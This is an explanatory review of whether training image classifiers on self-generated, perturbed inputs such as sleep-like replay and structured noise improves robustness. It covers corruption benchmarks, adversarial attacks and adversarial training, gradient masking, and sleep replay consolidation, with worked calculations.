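# Does training on self-generated, perturbed inputs make neural networks more robust?

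## What robustness is and what counts as a self-generated input

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs change in ways that should make no difference. The standard example is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "car" or "dog". A classifier that labels clean photographs well will often mislabel the same photographs after a little fog, blur or camera noise is added. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) points out that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse human viewers, even in new combinations. It also cites experiments in which people outperformed convolutional networks (then the usual design for image classifiers) on noisy and blurred pictures, even after the networks had trained on such pictures. Those networks date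 from about 2017, and the gap may well be smaller now.

Sleeping brains reactivate patterns of activity from waking life, often in altered form. Erik Hoel's overfitted brain hypothesis is that dreams distort experience so that the brain does not fit too closely to the particular things that happened to it. Several research groups have tried something similar with neural networks. They stop the flow of data and train the network for a while on inputs that it generates itself, usually noisy or distorted ones. If this makes networks more robust, the cause could be the distortion, the extra training data or the offline period, and many studies change all of these at once.

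### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A *corruption* is a change to the input that isn't designed to cause an error, such as fog that hides half of a car in a photograph, or the grain that a cheap sensor adds at dusk. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change that someone chose because it makes the network err. For example, shifting each colour value in a photograph of the car in full sunlight by a few parts in 255 can change the network's output from "car" to "truck", even though a person sees no difference.

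Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. For a random corruption $c$ from some family $C$, the expected loss is

$$R_{\text{corruption}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\ell\big(f(c(x)),\,y\big)$$

and for adversarial perturbations the worst-case loss is

$$R_{\text{adversarial}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

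where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $\delta$ for the change added to the image. Both formulas average over images. For each image, though, the expected loss averages over many changes, while the worst-case loss takes the single most damaging change inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. A network can do well on the average and fail completely on the worst case, because the damaging changes may fill so small a part of the ball that random draws almost never land there. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that networks can resist random noise and still remain vulnerable to attack.

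The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of $\delta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, size is the largest change to any single colour value, so the limit applies to each value separately. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. The most common setting is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon=8/255$. Image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so this setting allows each value to change by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

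*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, lists 98 published models with results at that size on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. It lists 20 with results at an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, its $\ell_\infty$ limit is 4/255. Sizes under the two norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.7, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

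### Measuring robustness

To measure robustness to corruptions, researchers apply a fixed set of changes to test images and count the errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is the small-image version. To calculate their score, mean corruption error, they add up a network's errors over the five severities of each corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average the ratios over all 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a newer and deeper network, scored 76.7. But ResNet-50 also had a lower error on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error first, they found almost no difference in robustness between the two networks.

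They also ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's own corruptions, because earlier work had found that training on one type of blur does not carry over to other types. So if a method adds noise during training, a good score on Gaussian noise is weak evidence that the network can handle fog. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it gives the network no prior knowledge of a corruption even when the same corruption comes up repeatedly. For example, a camera in fog takes thousands of foggy pictures in a row.

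Robustness to adversarial perturbations is usually measured by *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. *Clean accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly without perturbation. Robust accuracy means little without the attack size. For example, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 44.43% at 8/255, 19.06% at 16/255 and 6.78% at 32/255 for one low-compute form of adversarial training. Adversarial training trains the network at each step on the worst perturbation that an attack can find for each example.

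An attack is a search for $\delta$. The most popular one, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which to change each colour value so that the loss rises. It takes a small step of size $\eta$ that way, moves the result back into the ball if it has left it (the operation $P$), and repeats:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big)$$

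*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by AutoAttack and corrects the figures when someone finds a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. The best entry as of April 2026, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

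Robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to ordinary corruptions do not guarantee each other. In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) tested both on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks did better under PGD and AutoAttack, but a network with feedback connections between its layers, trained without adversarial examples, did better on every corruption except changes in contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence helped substantially against ordinary perturbations, even though other researchers had already refuted its claims of adversarial robustness.

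### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Computing the exact maximum in the worst-case formula is usually infeasible for networks of realistic size. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial perturbation exists or that the search missed one. Robust accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and Hein retested 49 published networks with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, with a drop of more than 10 percentage points for 13.

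A frequent cause is *gradient masking*, in which the network's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial perturbations still exist. This can happen unintentionally. If a network assigns its chosen label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss function shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD without a direction to follow. One network in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss, but 0.00% under PGD with a loss that avoids this problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes zero gradients in networks trained on voting data and traces them to the limits of floating-point numbers.

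Gradient masking matters here because randomness at test time and long chains of repeated computation can also cause it, and brain-inspired networks often have one or the other. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. To attack randomised networks, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed warning signs of masking: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, or an unlimited perturbation fails to reduce accuracy to zero. A defence without these signs may still mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun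 to treat the list as a sufficient test, and that it is inconclusive for networks with injected noise.

A better check is an *adaptive attack*, which is designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tested them adaptively. They concluded that designing these attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. One of the thirteen keeps only the most active units in each layer, so tiny input changes switch units on and off and make the gradient useless. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one network. AutoAttack cut that to 18.50%, and more restarts of the same attacks cut it to 7.40%. On another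 network with the same defence, an adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

That history is a reason for caution about recent brain-inspired results, including careful ones. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026) built a classifier from coupled oscillators with random starting states and reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without adversarial training. They averaged gradients over 20 random draws and ran several checks for masking. Their figure is higher than RobustBench's best, though they say the test protocols differ. The robust accuracy of another classifier that relies on stable dynamics fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on RobustBench when testers attacked it with perturbations computed on the conventional network it was built from. The new result may hold up, but it should count as provisional until outsiders have attacked the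 model.

### Replay, generators and the offline phase

*Replay* is the reactivation of stored or regenerated patterns from earlier experience, in a brain or in a network. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) reviews both. In sleeping rats, neurons that fire at particular places in a maze fire again in patterns that resemble the waking ones but don't match them exactly. In one experiment, the replayed paths included shortcuts the rats had never taken.

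Engineers borrowed replay to reduce forgetting, not to improve robustness. A network that learns new classes one after another tends to overwrite what it learned before, and mixing old examples with new ones prevents much of this. The old examples can be stored originals or the output of a *generator*, a model that produces inputs resembling its training data. With a generator, the originals don't have to be kept, but Hayes and colleagues note that it often has as many parameters as the classifier and is notoriously hard to train.

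An *offline phase* is a period of learning during which no external input arrives. (Machine learning papers also use "offline" in a different sense, for training on a fixed dataset.) A *self-generated input* is a training input that comes from the network itself, or from a generator or memory learned from the same experience, and not directly from the world. Showing the network a saved photograph again is replay, but the photograph is not self-generated. An adversarial example is not self-generated either, because it is a real photograph plus a computed change. If a generator has trained on a larger dataset than the classifier, its images bring in outside information, and any gain may come from that.

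### Five questions to ask of a method

Methods that go by names like "sleep" and "dreaming" differ more than the names suggest. Five questions sort them:

1. Where does the input come from?
2. What perturbs it, and how strongly?
3. Towards what target does training push the network's output?
4. Which learning rule changes the weights?
5. Does the learning happen offline?

In ordinary *data augmentation*, the programmer's code mirrors the labelled photograph of the car, crops it or adds random noise, and the altered copy keeps the label "car". Backpropagation, the standard learning rule, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it. This all happens during normal training, while the real photograph is available.

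Adversarial training starts from the same photograph and the same label, but the perturbation depends on the current state of the network. PGD runs for several steps inside the 8/255 ball until it finds a version of the car that the network labels "truck", or at least one with a high loss. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights so that this version also yields "car". Because the weights have changed by the next pass, the attack has to run again, so the procedure takes a lot of compute.

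In perturbed replay, the network processes a photograph, say of a car, and computes a code, which is a list of numbers. The code is stored in memory, but the photograph is not. During the offline phase, a generator turns the code back into a rough picture of the car, and the program blanks out a patch of it or blends it with another picture. The network then trains to recover the original code from the damaged picture. This training uses no labels, so if the network had encoded the car as something like a truck, replay would only make that mistake more stable. Other versions differ on the five questions. Some use random activity at the input instead of a picture and replace backpropagation with a local rule, which changes each connection according to the activity of the two units it joins.

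### Three comparisons for a fair test

Suppose the network labels 60% of foggy cars correctly before the offline phase and 66% after it. Perturbed replay then has a six-point gain over *no extra training*. A study needs that comparison, but the comparison cannot show what caused the gain, since the network also went through thousands of additional weight updates.

A run of *unperturbed replay with equal compute* separates the effect of the distortion from that of the additional training. It uses the same generator and the same number of inputs and updates, but without distorting the pictures. If it reaches 65%, the distortion accounts for one point of the six-point gain.

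The remaining comparison applies the same perturbations, blanked-out patches and blends, to the original photographs. If that gives 70%, an engineer who still has the photographs has no reason to generate anything, and replay is useful only where storage or privacy rules out keeping them. The schedule has to match as well. If the real photographs are mixed into normal training while the generated ones come in a separate block afterwards, a difference in results could come from either the source of the inputs or the timing. To measure what the offline phase itself contributes, a study would have to run the same inputs on both schedules.

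## How data augmentation and adversarial training make networks robust

Data augmentation and adversarial training are the established methods that training on self-generated inputs has to match. Both teach the network to give the same answer throughout a region around each training image. The simplest augmentation is random noise, and its effect on the network can be calculated.

### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

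Suppose that every time an image $x$ comes up, the training program adds a fresh random number $\xi_i$ to each colour value. The numbers are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The network has a single output $f(x)$, the target is $t$, and the loss is the squared error. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the output as a Taylor series:

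$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi^\top\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each colour value, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The next step is to put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Every term with a single $\xi_i$ averages to zero, and so does every product $\xi_i\xi_j$ of two different values, but $\xi_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. That leaves

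$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big(f(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\approx\big(f(x)-t\big)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2+\sigma^2\big(f(x)-t\big)\operatorname{tr}H$$

The last term is awkward, because it can be negative and has no lower limit. Bishop showed that it drops out. Without noise, the function that minimises the squared error is the average target for each input, and adding noise moves this minimum only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Near the minimum, then, $f(x)-t$ averages out over the targets to something of order $\sigma^2$, which makes the whole term of order $\sigma^4$ and negligible for small noise. (The published formula has an extra factor of ½ on this term, which makes no difference once the term is gone.) Training with small noise therefore gives the same network as training without noise on the loss

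$$\big(f(x)-t\big)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$$

This penalty on the squared size of a function's derivatives is a form of Tikhonov regularization. It flattens the function around the training images, so small changes in the input change the output less. The proof assumes a large dataset, a network flexible enough to come close to the average target, and small noise. When the noise is strong, the higher-order terms left out of the Taylor series can no longer be ignored.

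Bishop also covered cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which depends on the probability $p$ that the network assigns to the correct label. For this loss, the penalty is $\|\nabla p\|_2^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, up to a constant. If $p$ is the logistic function of a score $a$, this equals $p(1-p)\|\nabla a\|_2^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Noise therefore flattens the score mainly near the boundary between classes, where a small perturbation can change the predicted label.

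### Random noise and the worst case in a linear model

For a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$, the gradient is the weight vector $w$ everywhere and there are no second derivatives, so the result is exact for noise of any size. Write $e=t-w^\top x$ for the error on the clean image. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big(e-w^\top\xi\big)^2=e^2-2e\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top\xi\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\xi)^2\big]=e^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

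The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The remaining terms are the loss for ridge regression, which keeps weights small by penalising the sum of their squares.

An attacker who can change each colour value by at most $\epsilon$ does something else. For every value, the attacker looks at the sign of its weight and moves the value in the direction that pushes the output further from the target. Each value contributes $\epsilon|w_i|$, nothing cancels, and the error grows by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights:

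$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(e-w^\top\delta\big)^2=\big(|e|+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to compare adversarial training with older methods. On records of 442 diabetes patients, training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave almost the same weights as the lasso, which penalises the $\ell_1$ norm and sets many weights to exactly zero. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks gave weights similar to those from ridge regression.

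The gap between the two formulas depends on the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 colour values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the weights are equal and their $\ell_2$ norm is 1, each weight is about 0.018 and their sum is about 55.4. Suppose random noise moves each colour value independently up or down by 8/255, with equal probability. Most of the changes cancel, and the output shifts by about 0.03 (one standard deviation). An attacker with the same limit moves all the values in the same direction and shifts the output by $55.4\times 8/255\approx 1.74$. If the error on the clean image was 0.5, the noise raises the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.251, while the attack raises the squared error to about 5.

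Random noise would have to fall 55 standard deviations from its mean to do the same damage. Using stronger noise is also impractical, because to produce a typical shift of 1.74, the noise on each colour value would need a standard deviation of 1.74, which is more than the full range from black to white.

A model with a single weight of 1 and 3,071 weights of zero also has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, so noise training penalizes it just as much as the previous model. But the attack shifts its output by only 0.03, which makes the previous model 55 times as vulnerable. If the attack can shift a linear model's output only slightly, however, noise of the same size also has a small effect, because the $\ell_2$ norm is never larger than the $\ell_1$ norm.

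Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran the corresponding experiment on a real network, using images of handwritten digits and a large limit of 0.25 per pixel. They attacked with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on random noise made little difference, with an error of 86.2% when the noise was plus or minus 0.25 on each pixel and 90.4% when it was uniform between those limits. Training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%, though this probably overstates the network's robustness, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

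Real networks are not linear, though. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured their behaviour along straight lines through the input and found it unusually non-linear in the FGSM directions. The linear model shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, which is enough to distinguish noise from attacks, but it doesn't fully explain where adversarial examples come from.

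Some evidence from real networks suggests that robustness to attack brings robustness to noise. In *REST*, Duggal, Freitas and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in which adversarial training protected networks against several kinds of noise and blur, while training on Gaussian noise left networks less robust to attack. They applied adversarial training to a network that identifies the stage of sleep from patients' brain recordings. Under Gaussian noise, their network scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 for a leading earlier network. But they had also added a penalty that limits how much each layer amplifies its input, so the improvement can't be attributed to adversarial training alone.

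### Adversarial training step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard form of adversarial training. The aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that minimise the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. With their CIFAR-10 settings, training repeats these steps:

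1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Move each photograph to a random starting point inside the 8/255 ball around it.
3. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each, staying inside the ball.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed photographs and the original labels, and update the weights.
5. Throw the perturbed photographs away and take the next batch.

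The seven steps can move a colour value by up to 14/255, almost the full width of the ball, so the attack can reach nearly any point in it from its random start.

Step 4 needs justification because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, shows that the gradient at the exact maximum is still a correct direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since PGD finds only an approximate maximum and the loss isn't smooth everywhere, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many separate maxima with very similar losses. A single run is therefore usually about as good as many, at least among attacks that follow the gradient.

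Adversarial training takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training, because each photograph needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, where ordinary training needs one in total. It also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some of the networks ended up giving every image the same label, even though they could learn the task from clean images.

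Their best CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 56.1% under FGSM, a weaker attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

The obvious way to reduce computation is to replace the seven steps with one step of FGSM. This sometimes works for small perturbations, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way on large ones had no robustness to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes a sudden form of this failure, *catastrophic overfitting*, in which robust accuracy under multi-step attacks drops from its peak to nearly zero in the middle of training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) traces this to the narrow set of directions that a single step can produce.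 In its experiments, penalizing large weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the weights prevented it only some of the time.

### Lost clean accuracy and robust overfitting

The usual explanation for the lost clean accuracy is that the network must keep a whole ball around each training image on the correct side of the class boundary. This makes the boundary more complicated, so more new images fall on the wrong side.

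Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the training perturbation from 8/255 to 0.8/255 for CIFAR-10 images so close to the decision boundary that even the smaller perturbation changed their predicted label. Robust accuracy hardly changed and clean accuracy improved. The same reduction for the remaining images badly damaged robustness. Training with full-strength perturbations on borderline images therefore seems to lower clean accuracy while adding very little robustness. The finding comes from one small network on one dataset, although a training method based on it improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on two other datasets and with larger networks.

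A second problem is that adversarial training can go on for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images throughout training, at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. This decline, called *robust overfitting*, is much more severe than any overfitting these networks show in ordinary training, where training longer usually does no harm.

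The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a newer algorithm that many researchers regarded as a substantial advance. TRADES's published robust accuracy of 56.6% also relied on early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on the weights, blanking out patches of the images, and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes gave a more robust network, though results varied widely from one point in training to the next.

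Later methods have improved on early stopping. In *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024) periodically reset a random subset of the weights in the last layers before resuming adversarial training. With plain PGD training, a small CIFAR-10 network peaked at 52.32% robust accuracy and ended at 44.44%, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.08% to 83.98%. With the resets, robust accuracy peaked at 56.68% and ended at 56.46%. But the method also keeps a running average of the weights, and an older method that averages weights and softens the training labels had already nearly eliminated this drop, peaking at 54.59% and ending at 54.42%. The resets therefore probably account for about two points of the improvement.

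Robust overfitting complicates any test of an offline phase. A method that adds a sleep-like phase to adversarial training should be compared with a network whose training stopped at its best point. Otherwise, the method could show a gain of eight points simply because it interrupted the overfitting. The amount of data also matters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews proofs that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models. This is one reason to add generated images to adversarial training.

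### When training on one corruption helps with another

Training on foggy pictures is the direct way to make a network robust to fog. But nobody can list every corruption in advance, and training on one corruption can improve robustness to that corruption alone, as happens with types of blur.

The linear model helps to explain why. So far the noise on each colour value has been independent. If the noise values are correlated instead, with covariance matrix $C$, the same calculation gives an average penalty of

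$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\xi)^2\big]=w^\top C\,w$$

In the model with 3,072 equal weights, a passing cloud might raise or lower all the colour values together by a random amount with standard deviation 8/255. Each value changes about as much as it did under the coin tosses, but the output typically shifts by 1.74, as much as under the attack. The penalty is about 3 for this brightness change and 0.001 for independent noise. So a network can train on a lot of pixel noise without learning to ignore a modest change in brightness.

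For small corruptions of a non-linear network's input, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ replaces $w$. Training on one corruption should help with another if both move images in similar directions, and do little otherwise. This is only a rough guide for corruptions like rotation, which moves each image in a different direction, often a long way.

Most recent methods are designed to cover many kinds of perturbation at once. AugMix, from 2019, applies several chains of random operations, such as small rotations and colour changes, to copies of a photograph and blends the results with the original. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists successors that also mix artistic styles, spatial distortions and image frequencies, or combine several augmentations in an ensemble. TrivialAugment, from 2021, is much simpler and applies one random operation at a random strength to each image.

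Strong augmentation can make a picture so hard to recognise that full confidence in its label is no longer justified. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) tested lowering the label's confidence as the distortion gets stronger, at a rate based partly on studies of human vision. This helped less when training already combined several augmentations.

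*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) measures transfer by testing on both the standard corruption sets and newer "C-bar" sets, which contain more varied and less similar corruptions.

Noise is still a problem for large modern models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, on ImageNet-C. CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly starting at the third of five severity levels for Gaussian noise, and at the fourth for shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in low light. Of the 19 corruptions, only these two consistently lowered accuracy in all the networks tested. The evaluation left out the fifth level because the damage often hid the object completely.

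### Noise with the shape of a corruption

Neurons in the cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and this noise is correlated between neurons. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise with the right correlations would make an artificial network more robust.

The researchers started with a small trained network that sorts 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing into ten classes. They gave it clean pictures and modified versions, for example with motion blur, and computed the covariance matrix of the differences in its second layer's activity. They then froze the weights up to that layer and retrained the later layers for ten passes through the data, using only clean pictures and adding random noise with that covariance to the second layer's activity. For comparison, they also used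 independent noise with the same total variance.

The table gives the accuracy that Preble and colleagues measured when the structured noise came from the same modification as the test.

| Change to the test pictures | Structured noise | Independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Black square over part of the picture | 78% | 44% | 46% |
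| Gaussian noise | 82% | 62% | 59% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| AutoPGD attack, size 0.16 | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack, size 0.16 | 75% | 59% | 6% |

The structure of the noise mattered most for natural modifications. Independent noise did not improve accuracy on blurred or rotated inputs, while structured noise more than doubled it. Noise that varied in strength from unit to unit but had no correlations also failed to help with blur (29% accuracy), so the correlations must be responsible for the improvement. No form of noise helped with elastic distortion, however. Every form of noise helped somewhat against adversarial attacks.

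The gains on natural modifications mostly disappeared when the noise was shaped by a different modification. Noise shaped by rotation, motion blur, a change of perspective or a black square helped little with other modifications. But Gaussian noise and impulse noise (random black and white dots) could replace each other, and noise shaped by snow helped with changes in brightness. The covariance formula roughly predicts this, since Gaussian and impulse noise both change pixels individually, and snow brightens a picture.

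Noise shaped by attacks generalised much better. Using any one of three gradient-based attacks to shape it gave almost the same protection against all the attacks tested. Noise shaped by the network's response to plain Gaussian noise on the pictures worked about as well. At an attack size of 0.04 it gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for noise shaped by AutoPGD, and at 0.18 it gave 33% compared with 25%. So the useful structure probably depends less on attacks than on how the early layers pass on small pixel changes of any kind.

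Adversarial training still did better than structured noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under PGD at size 0.1. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Gradient masking may have inflated the robust accuracies, since Preble and colleagues don't describe averaging the gradients over many noise draws. The gradient-free Square Attack did less damage than the gradient-based attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking but doesn't rule it out.

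For the natural modifications, they also left out a comparison with ordinary training on the modified pictures, which their method needs anyway.

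## Sleep-like replay driven by random noise

*Sleep replay consolidation* (SRC) needs much less data than the method of Preble and colleagues, who used pairs of clean and modified images to shape their noise. After ordinary training, a program feeds the network random spikes and changes the weights by a local rule. This stage uses no labels or corrupted images, and the only information it keeps from the training data is the average brightness of each pixel. Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Biologically Inspired Sleep Algorithm for Artificial Neural Networks*, mainly to reduce forgetting, and found that it also helped with noisy and blurred images.

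### From ReLU units to spikes and back

SRC starts from a trained network of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The network has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), so each unit's output can stand for a firing rate. The sleep phase then goes as follows:

1. Replace each ReLU unit with a spiking unit that has a voltage. Keep the weights, but multiply them by a scale factor for each layer so that activity reaches the deeper layers.
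2. At each time step, make every input pixel fire or stay silent at random, with a rate proportional to its average brightness over the training images.
3. Add the weighted spikes to the voltage of each unit in the next layer. The voltage also leaks a little at every step. If it passes a threshold, the unit fires and the voltage returns to zero.
4. For each unit that fired, raise the weights from inputs that fired and lower the weights from inputs that stayed silent. Leave the weights into silent units alone.
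5. After the last time step, remove the scale factors and put the ReLU units back.

Write $s_i$ for the spike of the sending unit (1 or 0), $s_j$ for the receiving unit and $w_{ij}$ for the weight between them. Steps 3 and 4 are then

$$v_j\leftarrow\lambda v_j+\alpha\sum_i w_{ij}s_i,\qquad s_j=1\ \text{if}\ v_j>\beta$$

$$\Delta w_{ij}=s_j\big(a\,s_i-b\,(1-s_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the leak, $\alpha$ is the scale factor, $\beta$ is the threshold, and $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the increase and the decrease. This is a simple Hebbian rule, meaning that units that fire together strengthen their connection.

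The spikes pass through weights that training has shaped, so patterns from training can reappear in the deeper layers. This is why the process can be called replay, even though the pixels fire independently and the average of thousands of digits doesn't look like any digit. Tadros (2022) found some evidence of such replay in his doctoral thesis, *Sleeping Networks*, using a network that had learned handwritten digits. Units tuned to particular digits fired more during the sleep phase than a random set of units did.

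### One weight update in numbers

The settings below come from *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Networks Through Sleep-Like Replay* (2023), by Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues. They used a small convolutional network and MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each filter in the first layer is a 3-by-3 grid of weights that slides across the image. The leak $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the first threshold is 4.15.

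Suppose the scale factor is 2.78 and a unit's voltage is 3.90. Two of its nine pixels fire, and their weights are 0.20 and 0.05. The new voltage is

$$0.99\times3.90+2.78\times(0.20+0.05)=3.861+0.695=4.556$$

This is above 4.15, so the unit fires and its voltage returns to zero. The weights from the two firing pixels go up by 0.000387, to 0.200387 and 0.050387. The other seven go down by 0.000313, so a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.099687. (The published pseudocode subtracts a decrease that the settings list as a negative number. Taken literally, that would raise the weight, but the description in the text is clear that it should fall.)

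Each change is tiny, but a filter uses the same nine weights at all 676 positions in the picture, and the program sums the updates from all of them. If the filter's units fire at 100 positions in one time step, and the pixel under a given weight fired at 30 of these, the weight changes by $30\times0.000387-70\times0.000313\approx-0.010$. The sleep phase on MNIST lasts 222 time steps.

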